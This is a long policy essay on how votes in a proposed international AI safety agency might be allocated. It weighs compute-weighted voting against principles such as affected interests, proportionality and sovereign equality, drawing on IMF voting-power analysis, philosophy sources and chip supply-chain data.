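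A member can also have votes but no swings. The Council of the European Communities had six members from 1958 to 1972. France, Germany and Italy had 4 votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands had 2 each, and Luxembourg had 1. A decision needed 12 of the 17 votes. Luxembourg could be decisive only if the other members in favour had exactly 11 votes, which was impossible because they each had an even number. *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system* calls this probably the most famous case of a gap between weight and power.

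### A stylised AI agency

Suppose an AI agency has twelve members and 100 votes. Member A has 75 votes, member B has 15, and ten small members have 1 each. The shares of A and B roughly match those of the United States and China in the supercomputer figures.

Under either a simple majority or a two-thirds majority rule, A can pass any proposal alone and nothing can pass without it, so it has 100% of the voting power. B has 15 times as many votes as a small member, but neither has any influence because neither can ever change a result.

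If a proposal needs 80 votes, A has to find five more. It can get them from B or from any five small members. The other eleven members can combine in 2,048 ways, and the swings are as follows:

- **A** is decisive whenever the yes votes from the others come to at least 5. All 1,024 combinations that include B qualify, as do 638 without B, which makes 1,662.
- **B** is decisive when A votes yes along with no more than four small members. There are 386 such combinations.
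- **Each small member** is decisive when A votes yes, B votes no, and exactly four of the other nine small members vote yes. There are 126 such combinations.

The total is 3,308 swings, since there are ten small members. A therefore has about 50% of the voting power, B has 12%, and each small member has 4%. The power shares change quickly as the threshold moves:

| Votes needed | A | B | Each small member |
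|---|---|---|---|
| 51 to 75 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 76 | 99.5% | 0.05% | 0.05% |
| 78 | 83% | 2% | 1.5% |
| 80 | 50% | 12% | 4% |
| 83 | 45% | 40% | 1.5% |
| 85 | 50% | 50% | 0.05% |
| 86 to 90 | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| 95 | 25% | 25% | 5% |
| 100 | 8% | 8% | 8% |

A and B form a true duopoly only if a proposal needs 86 to 90 votes to pass. In that range, nothing can pass without both of them, and they need no one else. At 85, B has no formal veto, but passing a proposal without it would take A and all ten small members, so B's position is almost as strong as a veto. Above 90, A and B also need support from small members.

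For the IMF, *Optimising the decision threshold* finds that a threshold of 58% or 59% brings members' voting power closest to their weights. In the stylised agency, no threshold would bring both A's and B's power close to their weights. At a threshold of 78 votes, A has somewhat more power than its weight, but B has only 2% of the power with 15% of the votes. At a threshold where B's power matches its weight, A's power is far below its own weight.

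One limit of the index is that it makes A look weaker than it is. At a threshold of 80, A has only 50% of the power but can still block any proposal. IMF data show the same effect. *Computing the Power Distribution in the IMF* (Kurz 2016) found that at the 85% threshold, the Banzhaf power of the United States was almost the same as Japan's, even though only the United States could block a decision by itself. The two were close because nearly every combination of members that reaches 85% only just reaches it, so losing any large member would usually defeat the proposal. Shares of voting power should therefore be read alongside a list of who has a veto.

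The index also assumes that members decide independently and that every pattern of yes and no votes is equally likely (Kurz, Mayer and Napel, 2019, *Influence in Weighted Committees*). But real governments have allies and may vote with them. If five small members always voted with A, the group would reach the 80-vote threshold without B, and B would be powerless again. If all ten small members voted together instead, their 10 votes would give them as much power as B's 15, because A could reach 80 with either.

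### What the actual shares imply

China's position is weaker in the newer figures than in the stylised agency. The United States would hold 72% of the votes, China 10% and everyone else 18%, so the United States would decide alone at any threshold up to 72%, including two-thirds. China would have a veto only at thresholds above 90%, where the two countries' combined 82% could not pass anything without other states' votes.

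Whether any threshold could produce a duopoly depends on whether the second-largest member has more votes than all the smaller members combined. B does, with 15 votes against 10. China does not on the location figures, with 10% against 18%. It also falls short by ownership, unless the five big American firms and the other American owners together hold about 90% of the world's compute.

At the IMF's 85% threshold, other countries could block a decision by combining almost all of their 18% of the vote, but China could not block one alone with its 10%. This would give some protection to countries with a sizeable part of the 18%, but little to DR Congo or Barbados, whose votes would rarely be needed.

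Under a compute formula at ordinary thresholds, the United States alone would control the agency, so governments that object to domination by two states are partly objecting to the wrong thing. China would have as much reason to object as they do, and more means to act, since it is already setting up its own organisation. A duopoly could still arise without capacity weights if the rules named both countries as veto holders, as the draft treaty on superintelligence does for its executive council.

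### Who could change the formula

A second objection is that votes by capacity would entrench the leading states. Okolo and Raji (2026), in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, argue that concentrated investment creates a cycle in which economic power and power over governance reinforce each other. A capacity formula would make this cycle unusually direct, because states would receive votes for their compute and could use those votes to help decide who may build more.

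It matters a great deal whether the states that a formula favours can block its revision. In the stylised agency, A always can, because it has 75% of the votes. If an amendment needs two-thirds of the votes, A can also rewrite the formula alone, including in its own favour. If it needs 85%, A has to find partners, but the other members still can't change the formula without A. Drafters usually raise the threshold for amendments to protect minorities. Here a higher threshold stops A from making the formula worse for the others on its own, but it also lets A keep its veto for longer. With an 85% threshold, A's share of the votes would have to fall from 75% to 15% before the rest could amend the formula without it.

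The IMF is the best-known example of this problem. Changes to members' quotas need 85% of the votes, so the United States, with about 16.5%, can block them alone. In December 2010 the IMF's governors approved a reform that doubled total quotas and moved about 6% of quota shares to emerging and developing economies. The American government had helped negotiate the reform, but Congress did not approve it until December 2015. The new quotas took effect on 26 January 2016, as Kurz records.

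Other members thus waited five years for a reform that still left the American veto in place. A legislature with other priorities was enough to cause the delay, even without a plan in Washington to entrench American power. In an AI agency, a five-year delay could cover the whole period in which the most important decisions were made.

Quota realignment has made little progress since then. A review that ended in 2020 changed nothing, and the one in December 2023 ended with an agreement to raise all quotas in the same proportion, which leaves relative shares almost unchanged. In April 2026 *Optimising the decision threshold* still described a substantial difference between members' actual weights and the shares that economic data would give them. China, for example, has the world's second-largest economy but about 6% of the votes.

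The IMF comparison is limited because the United States cannot pass anything alone there. Its voting share is only just large enough to block decisions, so other members have had to accept delays but not decisions imposed by the United States. Under a compute formula, the United States would start with enough votes to block decisions and, under most voting thresholds, to pass them alone.

A large member that gives up votes might also lose less power than it appears to. If A gave five of its votes to the small members, it would have 70 and would still decide everything at a two-thirds threshold. A member's power can even rise when its weight falls. *Optimising the decision threshold* summarises research finding that an IMF reform in the 1970s reduced the voting weights of 38 countries but increased their Banzhaf power. States negotiating over an AI agency would need to bargain over the threshold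 and the vote shares together.

### Would the weights shift as AI capacity spreads?

Supporters of the formula can reasonably answer the charge of entrenchment by pointing out that votes follow capacity, so if India, France or Saudi Arabia builds more data centres, it gets more votes. The stock of AI chips also changes much faster than population or territory. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. At that rate, around 60% of all the compute ever sold is less than a year old.

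A newcomer could therefore gain votes quickly, but only by winning a large part of new sales. The United States' share of new compute was 78% in the first half of 2026. If the country starts with 72% of the total, that share would have to drop to about 63% for it to lose its two-thirds majority within a year, and to about 35% for its overall share to fall below half. Ownership has also become more concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that the five big American firms' share of the world's AI compute rose from 63% in early 2024 to 71% at the end of 2025.

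Forecasts do not suggest a rapid change. Europe 2031 assumes that by 2031 China will have around 15% of global compute, Europe 5%, and other countries outside the United States 11%. That would leave the United States with about 69%, still enough to pass a two-thirds vote alone. China would have slightly less than Europe and the other countries combined (16%), so it would narrowly miss the condition for a duopoly.

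Even 15% may be too high for China. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's main AI chipmaker, to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1% by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory chips.

Under a compute formula, the United States, as the largest voter, could also use export licences to affect how fast its rivals gain votes. In January 2026 it began to consider licences to sell China chips up to the level of Nvidia's H200. IFP, a think tank in Washington, estimates that the rule could allow exports of up to one million chips. An H200 does about as many calculations per second as an H100, and Epoch's figures imply a world total of roughly 20 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025. A million chips would therefore have been worth about 5% of the votes, which would have doubled China's official share by ownership.

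The reply would work only if compute spread much faster than it is spreading now and the US government allowed it to. The agency would also need to recalculate the weights automatically, on a fixed schedule and from data it could check. If each update needed a vote, the states about to lose influence could delay or block it, as in the IMF. Automatic updates have a drawback in a safety agency, because every government would know that it could gain votes by building more compute.

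Capacity might also spread without reaching most of the countries that object. The projects in Epoch's list would move votes to the Gulf, India, France and South Korea, but Barbados would still have almost none.

Even spreading votes very widely among the other members might not stop a large member from dominating. *Optimising the decision threshold* works through a case in which one member has 20% of the votes, 200 others share the rest equally, and a simple majority decides. The Banzhaf index gives the large member 98% of the voting power. When the 200 small members vote independently, their yes and no votes nearly cancel out, so a block of 20% almost always settles the result. The Shapley–Shubik index, which averages over the orders in which members could join a coalition, gives the large member only 25%, so the estimate depends heavily on the measure used. The small members could outvote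 the large one if about 125 of them voted together.

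## Why should a state with no frontier AI have a vote?

Most states would have no voting power if votes were weighted by compute, but that is not necessarily unjust. Barbados has no vote in the US Congress, whose laws affect Barbadians, and few people think it should have one. A government that objects to capacity-weighted voting on principle has to explain why an AI agency is different from Congress.

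It could use at least five arguments. Each combines a principle with a claim about AI, and they lead to different conclusions about votes.

| Argument | Principle | Claim about AI | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affected interests | Everyone whom a decision affects should have a say in it | Frontier AI could affect people in every state | Every people should have some say |
| Proportionality | Power over a decision should be proportional to stakes | Compute does not measure stakes | Votes should not follow compute |
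| Sovereign equality | States are legal equals, whatever they own | An agency would make rules for states | Each state should have one vote |
| Consent and domination | Nobody should be under another's unchecked power | A compute formula would let the United States decide alone | Other states need a way to refuse or stop decisions |
| Double exclusion | A state should not lose votes because others held it back | Export controls and past advantage partly determine who has compute | Votes should not follow compute |

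### People whom a decision affects should share in it

Political philosophers call the first principle the all-affected principle. It goes back to a maxim of Roman law that what touches everyone needs everyone's approval. Fung and Gray (2024), in *The All-Affected Principle*, trace the modern version to the political scientist Robert Dahl, who thought it was very likely the best general principle of inclusion. Dahl also saw that it might extend voting rights across borders, as when a friend in Latin America suggested, half seriously, that people there should vote in American elections.

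The philosopher Robert Goodin took the principle further in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007). The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A group has to settle who may vote before it can vote on anything, so it cannot settle that question democratically.
2. Electorates usually follow nationality, because people with a common territory and history tend to have interlinked interests. The interests are what matter, and nationality is only a rough guide to them.
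3. The electorate cannot consist of the people whom a decision *actually* affects. Who they are depends on what the group decides, which depends on who votes.
4. It should therefore consist of everyone whom any possible outcome could affect. Almost anything could reach the agenda, so this means giving "virtually everyone everywhere a vote on virtually everything decided anywhere".

An AI licensing decision illustrates the third step. Suppose an agency is considering a licence for a model that might help terrorists design a virus. If it refuses, the decision hardly affects anyone outside the laboratory, so nobody else had a right to vote. If it grants the licence and a virus spreads, the decision affects everyone, so everyone had a right to vote. The agency therefore cannot know whom to include in the vote until it has decided.

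Goodin regards a global electorate as an ideal that nobody could put into practice, and settles for compensation under international law. The ideal looks absurd for many decisions, such as a parking rule in Helsinki, which can't do much to people in Barbados. It is less absurd for frontier AI, since an engineered pandemic could kill people in both places. The greater difficulty is that the principle would also give Barbadians a claim to vote on American domestic AI law.

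Being affected is not always a grievance, either. In *Markets, Fairness, and the All-Affected Principle*, Christiano (2024) discusses the philosopher Robert Nozick's example of someone whose beloved chooses to marry another person. The rejected person has a great deal at stake but no right to a say. Christiano replies that some choices are protected. Similarly, an American company that ruins a foreign rival by designing better chips does not obviously owe it a vote. *Against the Principle of All Affected Interests* argues more generally that advocates of global democracy do not explain clearly enough what is wrong with being affected.

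Defenders can narrow the principle, as Mark Warren does in a chapter of *Subjection, Interaction, Power, and Domination* (2024). He limits it to people's fundamental interests in developing themselves and governing their own lives, and gives stronger claims to those whom a decision affects more. Protection from mass death would be a fundamental interest on any plausible list, but winning a commercial race might not be. The argument is therefore strongest when an agency decides about safety. But it establishes only that every people should have some say, and supporters of a compute formula might try to meet that requirement by offering Barbados a tiny fraction of a vote.

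### Power should be proportional to stakes

Brighouse and Fleurbaey's *Democracy and Proportionality* (2010) proposes that power in any decision should be proportional to individual stakes. A person's stake is how much the decision affects their interests, which include how well their life goes and not just money. On this view, equal votes are right in a national election because citizens have roughly equal stakes across everything a government does. When stakes are very unequal, equal votes let people with little at stake overrule people with a lot to lose.

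Brighouse and Fleurbaey defend the principle partly as a way to show equal respect and partly as a way to give people more control over their own lives. They also prove a simple theorem. For a choice between two options, *x* and *y*, give each voter a weight equal to the difference the choice makes to that voter's interests:

weight of voter *i* = | f(Iᵢ(*x*)) − f(Iᵢ(*y*)) |

Here Iᵢ measures how well voter *i* does under an option, and f is a function that can count a loss to a badly-off person more heavily than the same loss to a rich one. If everyone votes for the option that is better for them, the votes for *x* add up to the total gains from choosing *x* and the votes for *y* add up to the total losses, so *x* wins exactly when the gains are larger.

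The theorem supports neither a compute formula nor one state, one vote. In the twelve-member agency of the previous section, member A has 75 of the 100 votes under a compute formula. Suppose that permitting a training run would benefit A by 30 units and harm each of the other eleven members by 5. The total harm is 55, so the proposal should fail, but A can pass it alone. If the harm were only 2 units each, or 22 in total, the proposal should pass, but under one state, one vote it would lose by 11 to 1.

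To see how badly compute measures stakes, consider Bangladesh, which has about 2% of the world's people and no frontier developer:

- **A cyberattack.** The damage depends on how much a country relies on computer networks and how well it defends them. In 2016 hackers stole $81 million from Bangladesh's central bank. Owning few AI chips gives a country no protection from attackers who use someone else's, and may leave it with weaker defences.
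- **An engineered pandemic.** Deaths would depend mainly on the number of people, how close together they live and the quality of their hospitals. Bangladesh is populous, crowded and fairly poor, so its share of the deaths could easily exceed its 2% share of the population.
- **Mass job loss.** If AI replaced workers worldwide, the United States could tax the AI companies and pay its unemployed. Bangladesh could lose export industries to automated factories abroad and have no AI companies of its own to tax.

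In each case Bangladesh has a large stake and almost no compute. Some stakes might even be lower for countries with more AI capacity, because they can use advanced AI for defence and collect revenue from it.

Compute is relevant because it roughly measures how much a country would lose from strict limits on training. Those losses would fall mostly on Americans. But they are only one of the stakes in the decision, and largely a financial one. *The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes* (Angell and Huseby, 2020) points out that money is a poor guide to the strength of an interest. A billionaire might lose a fortune if a project is cancelled, but a few poor people could have more at stake if the project would deprive them of a site essential to their way of life. This also counts against weighting votes by investment.

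The leading states might say instead that they understand AI best. Brighouse and Fleurbaey reject expertise as a reason for extra votes, because knowing how a technology works gives no one the right to represent other people's interests. Experts can legitimately have more influence by persuading voters. American officials could do the same in an agency, and other governments would probably listen.

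Proportionality is difficult to apply because stakes are hard to measure. The theorem requires new weights for every pair of options, and Brighouse and Fleurbaey present the principle as a general guide, not a ready-made method. Goodin, in the 2024 volume that includes Warren's chapter, accepts that a body with a single purpose, such as a water board, may need unequal votes, because it doesn't decide enough different issues for its members' stakes to balance out. An AI agency is such a body, but if it asked governments to state their stakes, they would have a strong reason to exaggerate.

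One way around this is to give each voter a fixed number of points to spread over many decisions. Bangladesh could then put many of its points into pandemic safeguards and none into chip standards. Angell and Huseby reject a fixed total, arguing that a person affected by many decisions deserves more say overall. A fixed total would also do little for a country with high stakes in almost all the agency's decisions.

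Population is a cruder measure, but governments can't inflate it much, and it tracks at least the deaths in a pandemic. Christiano holds that larger societies have larger stakes in negotiations between states, and adds that exposure matters too. The average Bangladeshi has more at stake in climate talks than the average American, so Bangladesh should have more say than its population alone would justify. Both the all-affected principle and proportionality therefore point towards allocating votes by population or exposure, rather than giving Bangladesh and Barbados the same number.

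### States are equal in law

Article 2(1) of the UN Charter bases the organisation on the sovereign equality of all its members. In 1970 the General Assembly declared that states have equal rights and duties whatever their economic, social or political differences. Differences in AI capacity seem to be of the same kind, so they should not affect a state's legal standing.

Sovereign equality supports Barbados's case for one state, one vote, but the inference from equal standing to equal votes is weak. The UN Charter itself gives five members a veto in the Security Council, and nearly all UN members have joined the IMF despite its weighted votes. Sovereign equality does mean that no state can legislate for another without its consent. But a state that signs a treaty with unequal votes has consented to them, and has exercised its sovereignty by signing.

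Another moral question is why states, rather than people, should be equal. In *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, Buchanan and Keohane (2006) call it a fiction that all states are moral agents worthy of respect, however they treat their citizens. The fiction might be worth keeping because it protects weak states from strong ones, but Buchanan and Keohane reply that requiring every state's consent would also let tyrannies deny legitimacy to valuable institutions.

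Sovereign equality therefore works better as a presumption than as a proof. It gives an agency's founders a familiar starting point, and they must justify any departure from it. It also supports an equal right to refuse new obligations, but that right is different from an equal share of the votes.

### Consent and domination

If votes were allocated by compute, the United States could pass rules for every other member and veto rules for itself at ordinary voting thresholds. The other members would then be dominated in the sense used in political philosophy, meaning that they would be subject to someone's power without any effective way to check it.

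An agency might require inspections of data centres in Malaysia or refuse a licence to a laboratory in Pakistan. Such decisions would bind states that had no real part in making them, so the argument that states should consent to the rules that bind them applies directly.

By contrast, a limit on the largest training runs would mainly bind American companies. If only the people a rule binds should make it, Americans have the best claim to make this one, and Barbadians have almost none. Goodin's 2007 paper shows why this test is too narrow with the example of a fishing quota, which binds only a country's own fishermen but also affects foreign ones.

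Barbados can object that the United States would be the judge in its own case. The US government would decide how much risk American companies may impose on everyone else, while collecting much of the profit in taxes. This conflict of interest is a good reason to deny Washington sole control, but a weaker reason for equal votes, since an independent technical panel or a court could also remove it.

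Supporters of the formula can answer that nobody has to join. Buchanan and Keohane doubt that this kind of choice is voluntary enough to matter. A weak state can in theory stay out of the World Trade Organization, but doing so would harm it so much that joining hardly shows free consent. Staying out of an AI agency could do even more harm if the agency could cut off AI-related trade, as in Forethought's plan.

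Christiano identifies a more general problem with voluntary agreements. The party with the most at stake usually has the least bargaining power, because it would lose the most without a deal. Bargaining therefore tends to give parties less power the more they have at stake, which is the opposite of what the proportionality principle requires. If Bangladesh accepted 0.01% of the votes in return for access to medical AI, that would mainly be evidence that it needed the AI.

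So far, rule-making without most states has had fairly mild effects. *Architecture Without an Architect* (Chesterman, 2026) confirms that only the G7 members were in all seven of the main AI initiatives, but it also describes international responses to AI as overwhelmingly non-binding. The absent states could therefore mostly ignore those responses, which they could not do with an agency that controlled who may train a model.

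### Counting exclusion twice

The last argument concerns how some states came to have so much capacity. If the United States restricts a country's access to chips, that country falls behind in AI. If votes are then allocated by compute, the restriction also deprives it of influence over the rules, including any rules about chips.

Export controls are only part of this history. Okolo and Raji describe a chain of disadvantage that begins with schools. An estimated 70% of children in low- and middle-income countries cannot read a simple text by age ten, and only 27% of people in low-income countries use the internet. Countries that train good researchers often lose them to richer countries, which can offer higher salaries and better equipment.

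The argument fits China better than it fits most of the states that would make it. Without export controls, China would have more chips, but DR Congo and Barbados would still have hardly any. Their complaint has to rest on the longer history, only some of which is unjust. American companies also gained their lead by taking expensive risks that others declined.

However, the objection doesn't depend on the exclusion being unjust. Suppose the controls are fully justified because they keep advanced chips from a hostile army. That still wouldn't justify denying the country's people a say over the risk that someone else's model starts a pandemic, and a compute formula would deny them that say automatically.

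If the argument works, it rules out allocating votes by financial stake as well as by compute, because wealth has much the same history. It does little to show how votes should be allocated instead.

### The population problem with equal votes

One state, one vote treats governments equally but gives a person in a small country a much larger share of the vote than a person in a large one. Each person's share is one divided by their country's population, so dividing the larger country's population by the smaller's shows how many times larger the share is in the smaller country. The table uses UN population estimates for 2025.

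| Country | Population | Say per person, compared with an Indian |
|---|---|---|
| Tuvalu | About 9,500 | 154,000 times |
| Barbados | 283,000 | 5,200 times |
| Finland | 5.6 million | 260 times |
| Pakistan | 255 million | 5.7 times |
| United States | 347 million | 4.2 times |
| India | 1.46 billion | 1 |

The 97 smallest UN members together have less than 5% of the world's people, but they would hold a majority of the 193 votes if each state had one. That is hard to defend for anyone who objects to allocating votes by compute because everyone bears the risks of AI.

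By this measure equal votes are in one respect worse than votes by compute. If the United States had 72% of the votes and China 10%, an American would have about 29 times as much say as a Chinese citizen. That is a large gap, but tiny beside the one between Tuvalu and India. (A comparison with DR Congo would look far worse, since its share of compute is close to zero.)

Still, what a state can do with its votes also matters, not just how many it has per person. Tuvalu could impose nothing on India with 0.5% of the votes, while the United States could impose almost anything with 72%. Extra votes for very small states are a serious problem only when many of those states vote together, which they might do on some questions but probably not on all.

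Small peoples also have a claim to some extra weight. If votes were allotted by population, Tuvaluans would have about one vote in 870,000 and could lose every time. Abizadeh, in *Counter-Majoritarian Democracy*, argues that pure majority rule conflicts with political equality because it ignores the power that comes from numbers, and so cannot explain the inequality that persistent minorities face. That is a reason to give Tuvalu more weight than its population alone would, but it is hard to believe that it justifies a factor of 154,000.

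### Governments may not speak for their people

All five arguments, except perhaps the one from sovereign equality, are ultimately about people, but an agency would give the votes to governments. North Korea's government, for example, would vote on behalf of 26 million people who did not choose it and cannot remove it, and it might care more about acquiring dangerous AI than about protecting them.

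Brighouse and Fleurbaey partly answer this by arguing that when people cannot represent themselves, as with young children and future generations, the trustee most likely to take proper account of their interests should use their share of power. Some governments plainly fail this test, but it isn't obvious who would do better. A foreign government would usually know less about those people and have even less reason to care.

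This difficulty doesn't strengthen the case for capacity-weighted voting, which would also give votes to China, whose government is not democratic. The American government answers to American voters, and Buchanan and Keohane note that democracies tend to disregard the interests of foreigners. Giving the United States the votes of governments that misrepresent their people would not give those people a voice. An agency could instead require voting members to meet some human rights standard, but it would then lose members whose territory it might need to inspect.

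### A say without a vote

A people could also have influence without votes. Fung and Gray mention protest, the right to speak in an official debate, and a duty on decision-makers to review how their choices affect others. For an AI agency, three options seem most relevant.

**Consultation** is the easiest alternative to a vote. The agency could publish draft decisions, take comments from every government and reply to them. This would give it information that the US government lacks, such as how a model fails in Bengali. But the agency would not have to act on a comment from Bangladesh, even after considering it carefully.

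**Letting each state veto its own obligations** would protect Pakistan from licensing rules it had not accepted. It would not protect states from harm that starts abroad, because Barbados could refuse every duty under the treaty and still be harmed by a model the agency had allowed. It would also let any country, including the one with most of the compute, opt out of safety rules.

Goodin's fallback is to compensate those harmed. This could work reasonably well for lost jobs or a damaged power grid, if investigators could trace the harm and a court could make those responsible pay. But compensation cannot help people who have died in a pandemic, and no company or government could cover the cost of a large enough disaster.

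The content of the rules may matter more than having a vote on them. Fung and Gray report the philosopher Anna Stilz's objection that a right to participate is an unreliable way to protect important interests, since a minority can take part and still lose. A binding ban on the most dangerous training runs would protect Tuvalu more than one vote in 193. But somebody has to adopt the ban, interpret it and keep it in force. When the possible harm is irreversible, a state has good reason to want the power, alone or with others, to block a decision before it takes effect.

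### What an unequal rule would have to show

None of this proves that unequal votes are always illegitimate. Buchanan and Keohane argue that an institution can have the right to make rules without being fully just, because waiting for perfect justice would mean giving up institutions that the world needs. They also reject global democracy as a test of legitimacy, since no worldwide political community exists to support it. Their alternative, the Complex Standard, combines several requirements. The table applies it to an AI agency that allocates votes by compute.

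| Requirement | What the agency would have to show |
|---|---|
| Ongoing consent of democratic states | Most democracies, including those with little compute, keep agreeing to the formula |
| Minimal moral acceptability | It does not persist in violating basic human rights, such as physical security |
| Comparative benefit | It does more good than having no agency, and no feasible alternative would do much better |
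| Integrity | It enforces its rules against American companies as strictly as against others |
| Openness to challenge | It publishes its reasons, lets outsiders check them and can revise whom it answers to |

The middle three requirements count in an institution's favour to the degree that it meets them, and a very valuable institution might be legitimate even if it fails one.

Comparative benefit is the best defence of a compute formula. Buchanan and Keohane think that powerful states generally threaten weak ones less inside an institution than outside it. If the alternative were unrestrained American development, a bad agency might be better for Bangladesh than none. *Democracy, Legitimacy, and Global Governance* (Lefkowitz 2016) likewise allows that international institutions can have some legitimacy because of the good they do, even if they are neither democratic nor based on a fair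 agreement. But the defence fails if the United States would also join an agency with a fairer rule that worked about as well. It therefore depends on predicting American behaviour, and American negotiators have an incentive to make the prediction as bleak as possible.

Voting by AI capacity would make the agency's integrity harder to show. Buchanan and Keohane cite research that found the IMF repeatedly relaxed its lending conditions during the 1990s for countries with rich and powerful patrons. In an AI agency, the most powerful patron would also be home to most of the companies under inspection.

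The formula probably does worst on openness to challenge. Buchanan and Keohane give the example of the World Bank, which has long been highly accountable, but to its biggest donors, and this may only perpetuate its defects. An agency that answered mainly to the United States would have the same problem. Outsiders would also struggle to check its work, since much of the evidence about frontier models is a commercial or military secret. And if the United States could block any change to the formula, the other members could criticise the terms of accountability but not revise them without its consent.

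Buchanan and Keohane admit that respect for basic human rights does not answer the complaint that rich countries dominate global institutions unfairly. As a remedy, they propose continuing public argument, in which journalists, campaigners and researchers gather information and national legislatures impose penalties. This could restrain an agency whose mistakes come to light gradually, but it would protect Bangladesh much less against a single decision to permit a catastrophic training run.

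## Should votes follow responsibility and the power to enforce?

The states that host frontier laboratories might have a claim to more votes for any of four reasons. An agency's rules would burden them the most, they are responsible for much of the risk, the agency would need their help to enforce its decisions, and they could refuse to join.

It might also be a reason to give them something weaker than a majority of the votes, such as an opt-out or a veto. An opt-out lets a state refuse a new rule for itself while others adopt it, and a veto lets it stop the rule for everyone. A state with a majority of the votes can also impose rules on states that voted against them. On current figures, a formula based on compute would give the United States a majority, so supporters of the formula have to show that the United States needs power over other states as well as protection from them.

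### The states that pay

A ban on very large training runs would fall mainly on American companies, while Barbados would give up nothing it has today. Voters who benefit from a rule but lose nothing by it tend to make it too strict, so an assembly with equal votes might well ban training runs that were worth their risks. It seems unfair for 192 states to impose losses that fall mainly on one.

The unfairness comes from binding the United States without its consent, and an opt-out would prevent that. The World Health Organization (WHO) uses one for its International Health Regulations. Each state has one vote in the WHO's assembly, which adopts amendments to the regulations. An amendment then binds every member except those that reject it within a fixed period. The United States rejected the 2024 amendments in July 2025, so they did not bind it, but it could not stop other countries from accepting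 them.

But an opt-out would also let the United States escape the limits that matter most. To prevent this, the treaty itself could set the first limits, so that a state accepts them by joining, and allow opt-outs only from stricter limits adopted later.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), also fixes limits from the start, including a ban on training runs above 10²⁴ floating-point operations. But it protects the leading states by letting either the United States or China veto a lasting change to that limit.

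The effect of a veto depends on which rule stays in force when members disagree. If the treaty begins with no limit on training, the United States can veto any proposed limit and so protect American companies. If it begins with a strict limit, the United States can stop other states from loosening it. Barbados might reasonably accept an American veto under the strict treaty and reject the same veto under the permissive one.

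Other states would bear burdens too. Under MIRI's draft, people could keep using models trained before the ban, including the 50 to 100 that had already exceeded the limit by mid-2025, but Pakistan could not train its own equivalent. Countries with data centres would have to admit inspectors, and companies that make chipmaking equipment would lose sales. If states earned votes by accepting obligations, these countries would deserve some too, and compute would be a poor measure of how many.

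MIRI would have the members of the executive council fund the agency, so the United States and China would initially both pay for it and make its decisions. But *The Global Democratic Deficit* (2026), a working paper from the World Inequality Lab, found that selling votes at a fixed price favours rich states. Relative to the size of their economies, low-income countries pay 26 times as much for voting power in the IMF, where high-income countries hold 70% of the votes. An agency could instead scale contributions to national income and let its largest contributors block a budget they would have to fund.

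The UN reached roughly that compromise in the 1980s. In 1985 the US Congress passed the Kassebaum Amendment, threatening to cut American contributions unless votes on the budget became proportional to payments. *Reconciling Power and Equality* (2000) includes this among the disputes it describes between large and small states. The General Assembly kept equal votes but agreed in 1986 to seek consensus on the budget, which gave the United States a way to resist spending.

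### The states that create the risk

The argument from responsibility begins with the fair point that nobody can reasonably blame a state for a decision it had no power over. Suppose an assembly ordered an American laboratory to share a powerful model with every member, and terrorists then used the model to make a weapon. The United States could say that it had voted against sharing and that the majority was to blame. If other states want to hold the United States responsible for American AI, they have to leave it some authority over that AI.

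This supports a right to refuse an order to do something dangerous, but not a right to decide how much danger to impose on others. Because a drug company is responsible for the side effects of its medicines, governments make it test the medicines and pay for the harm they cause. They don't give it seats on the drug regulator in proportion to its sales.

The UN climate convention treats responsibility the same way. Its members have "common but differentiated responsibilities", and developed countries are supposed to lead in cutting emissions and help pay for action elsewhere. Each state still has one vote, though in practice members decide by consensus. China produces nearly a third of the world's carbon dioxide emissions but has no more votes than Tuvalu. If votes followed emissions, the largest emitters would set the limits on their own emissions, and a state could gain influence by polluting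 more.

The comparison shows that states will join an institution that gives the main sources of a risk more duties but no more votes. Global emissions have risen a great deal since the climate convention began, so the comparison does not show that such an institution works well. A supporter of unequal votes could argue that the climate talks would have achieved more if the largest emitters had made the decisions among themselves. That may be true, but it would justify unequal votes by their effectiveness rather than by the emitters' responsibility for the risk.

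Votes based on compute don't reward responsibility in the sense of being careful, though a careful state might deserve more trust than a reckless one. Compute measures how much danger a state's companies could create, and a government gets the same number of votes for a chip whether it regulates that chip well or badly. An agency could try to reward safety research or a good inspection record instead, but it would need an independent body to judge the records, and it might do better to let that body make the decisions.

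### The states that can enforce the rules

A ban on a training run does little unless somebody can stop the run. Only a few states can impose sanctions that hurt, or disrupt a distant data centre if diplomacy fails. MIRI's draft relies on such measures, starting with diplomatic pressure and sanctions and escalating if necessary. If weak states could outvote strong ones, they could order enforcement and expect the strong states to take the risks. The strong states might refuse. *Reconciling Power and Equality* makes the general point that an organisation's formal decisions can't depart too far from the underlying balance of power.

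The argument that votes should follow the power to enforce is weakest for the United States, the state it would benefit most. The United States could enforce a rule against Pakistan or perhaps China, but it would be unlikely to impose sanctions on itself, and most of the companies that an agency would need to restrain are American. Giving the United States more votes because it can punish other states would not make those companies comply.

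Being able to carry out a decision is also different from having the right to make it. Police enforce laws without getting extra votes in the legislature. But an enforcer can fairly ask for control over its own people and equipment. Article 44 of the UN Charter applies this idea to troops. Before the Security Council asks a state outside the Council for troops under a standing agreement, it must invite that state to take part in decisions about how to use them. States never concluded these agreements, so the Council has not had to apply the article. An AI agency could similarly let a state decide whether to join in a sanction or a raid, without giving it more votes on who may train a model.

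#### Chips, data centres and ports

Much of the power to enforce AI rules lies outside the United States and China. No country has a complete domestic supply chain for frontier chips, as *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* notes. American companies design most of the chips, and Taiwan manufactures most of them. Only the Dutch company ASML sells the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the chips' finest patterns. Japanese companies make most of the light-sensitive coatings for that process, and South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung make most of the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need.

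The United States has already had to rely on some of these countries. In 2022 it restricted exports of advanced chipmaking equipment to China, but Chinese chipmakers could still buy important machines from Dutch and Japanese companies. The Netherlands and Japan introduced their own restrictions in 2023, under US pressure. A supplier's restrictions would also start to matter fairly quickly, because much of the world's AI compute is less than a year old. Existing chips would keep working, but a country that could not buy new ones would fall behind.

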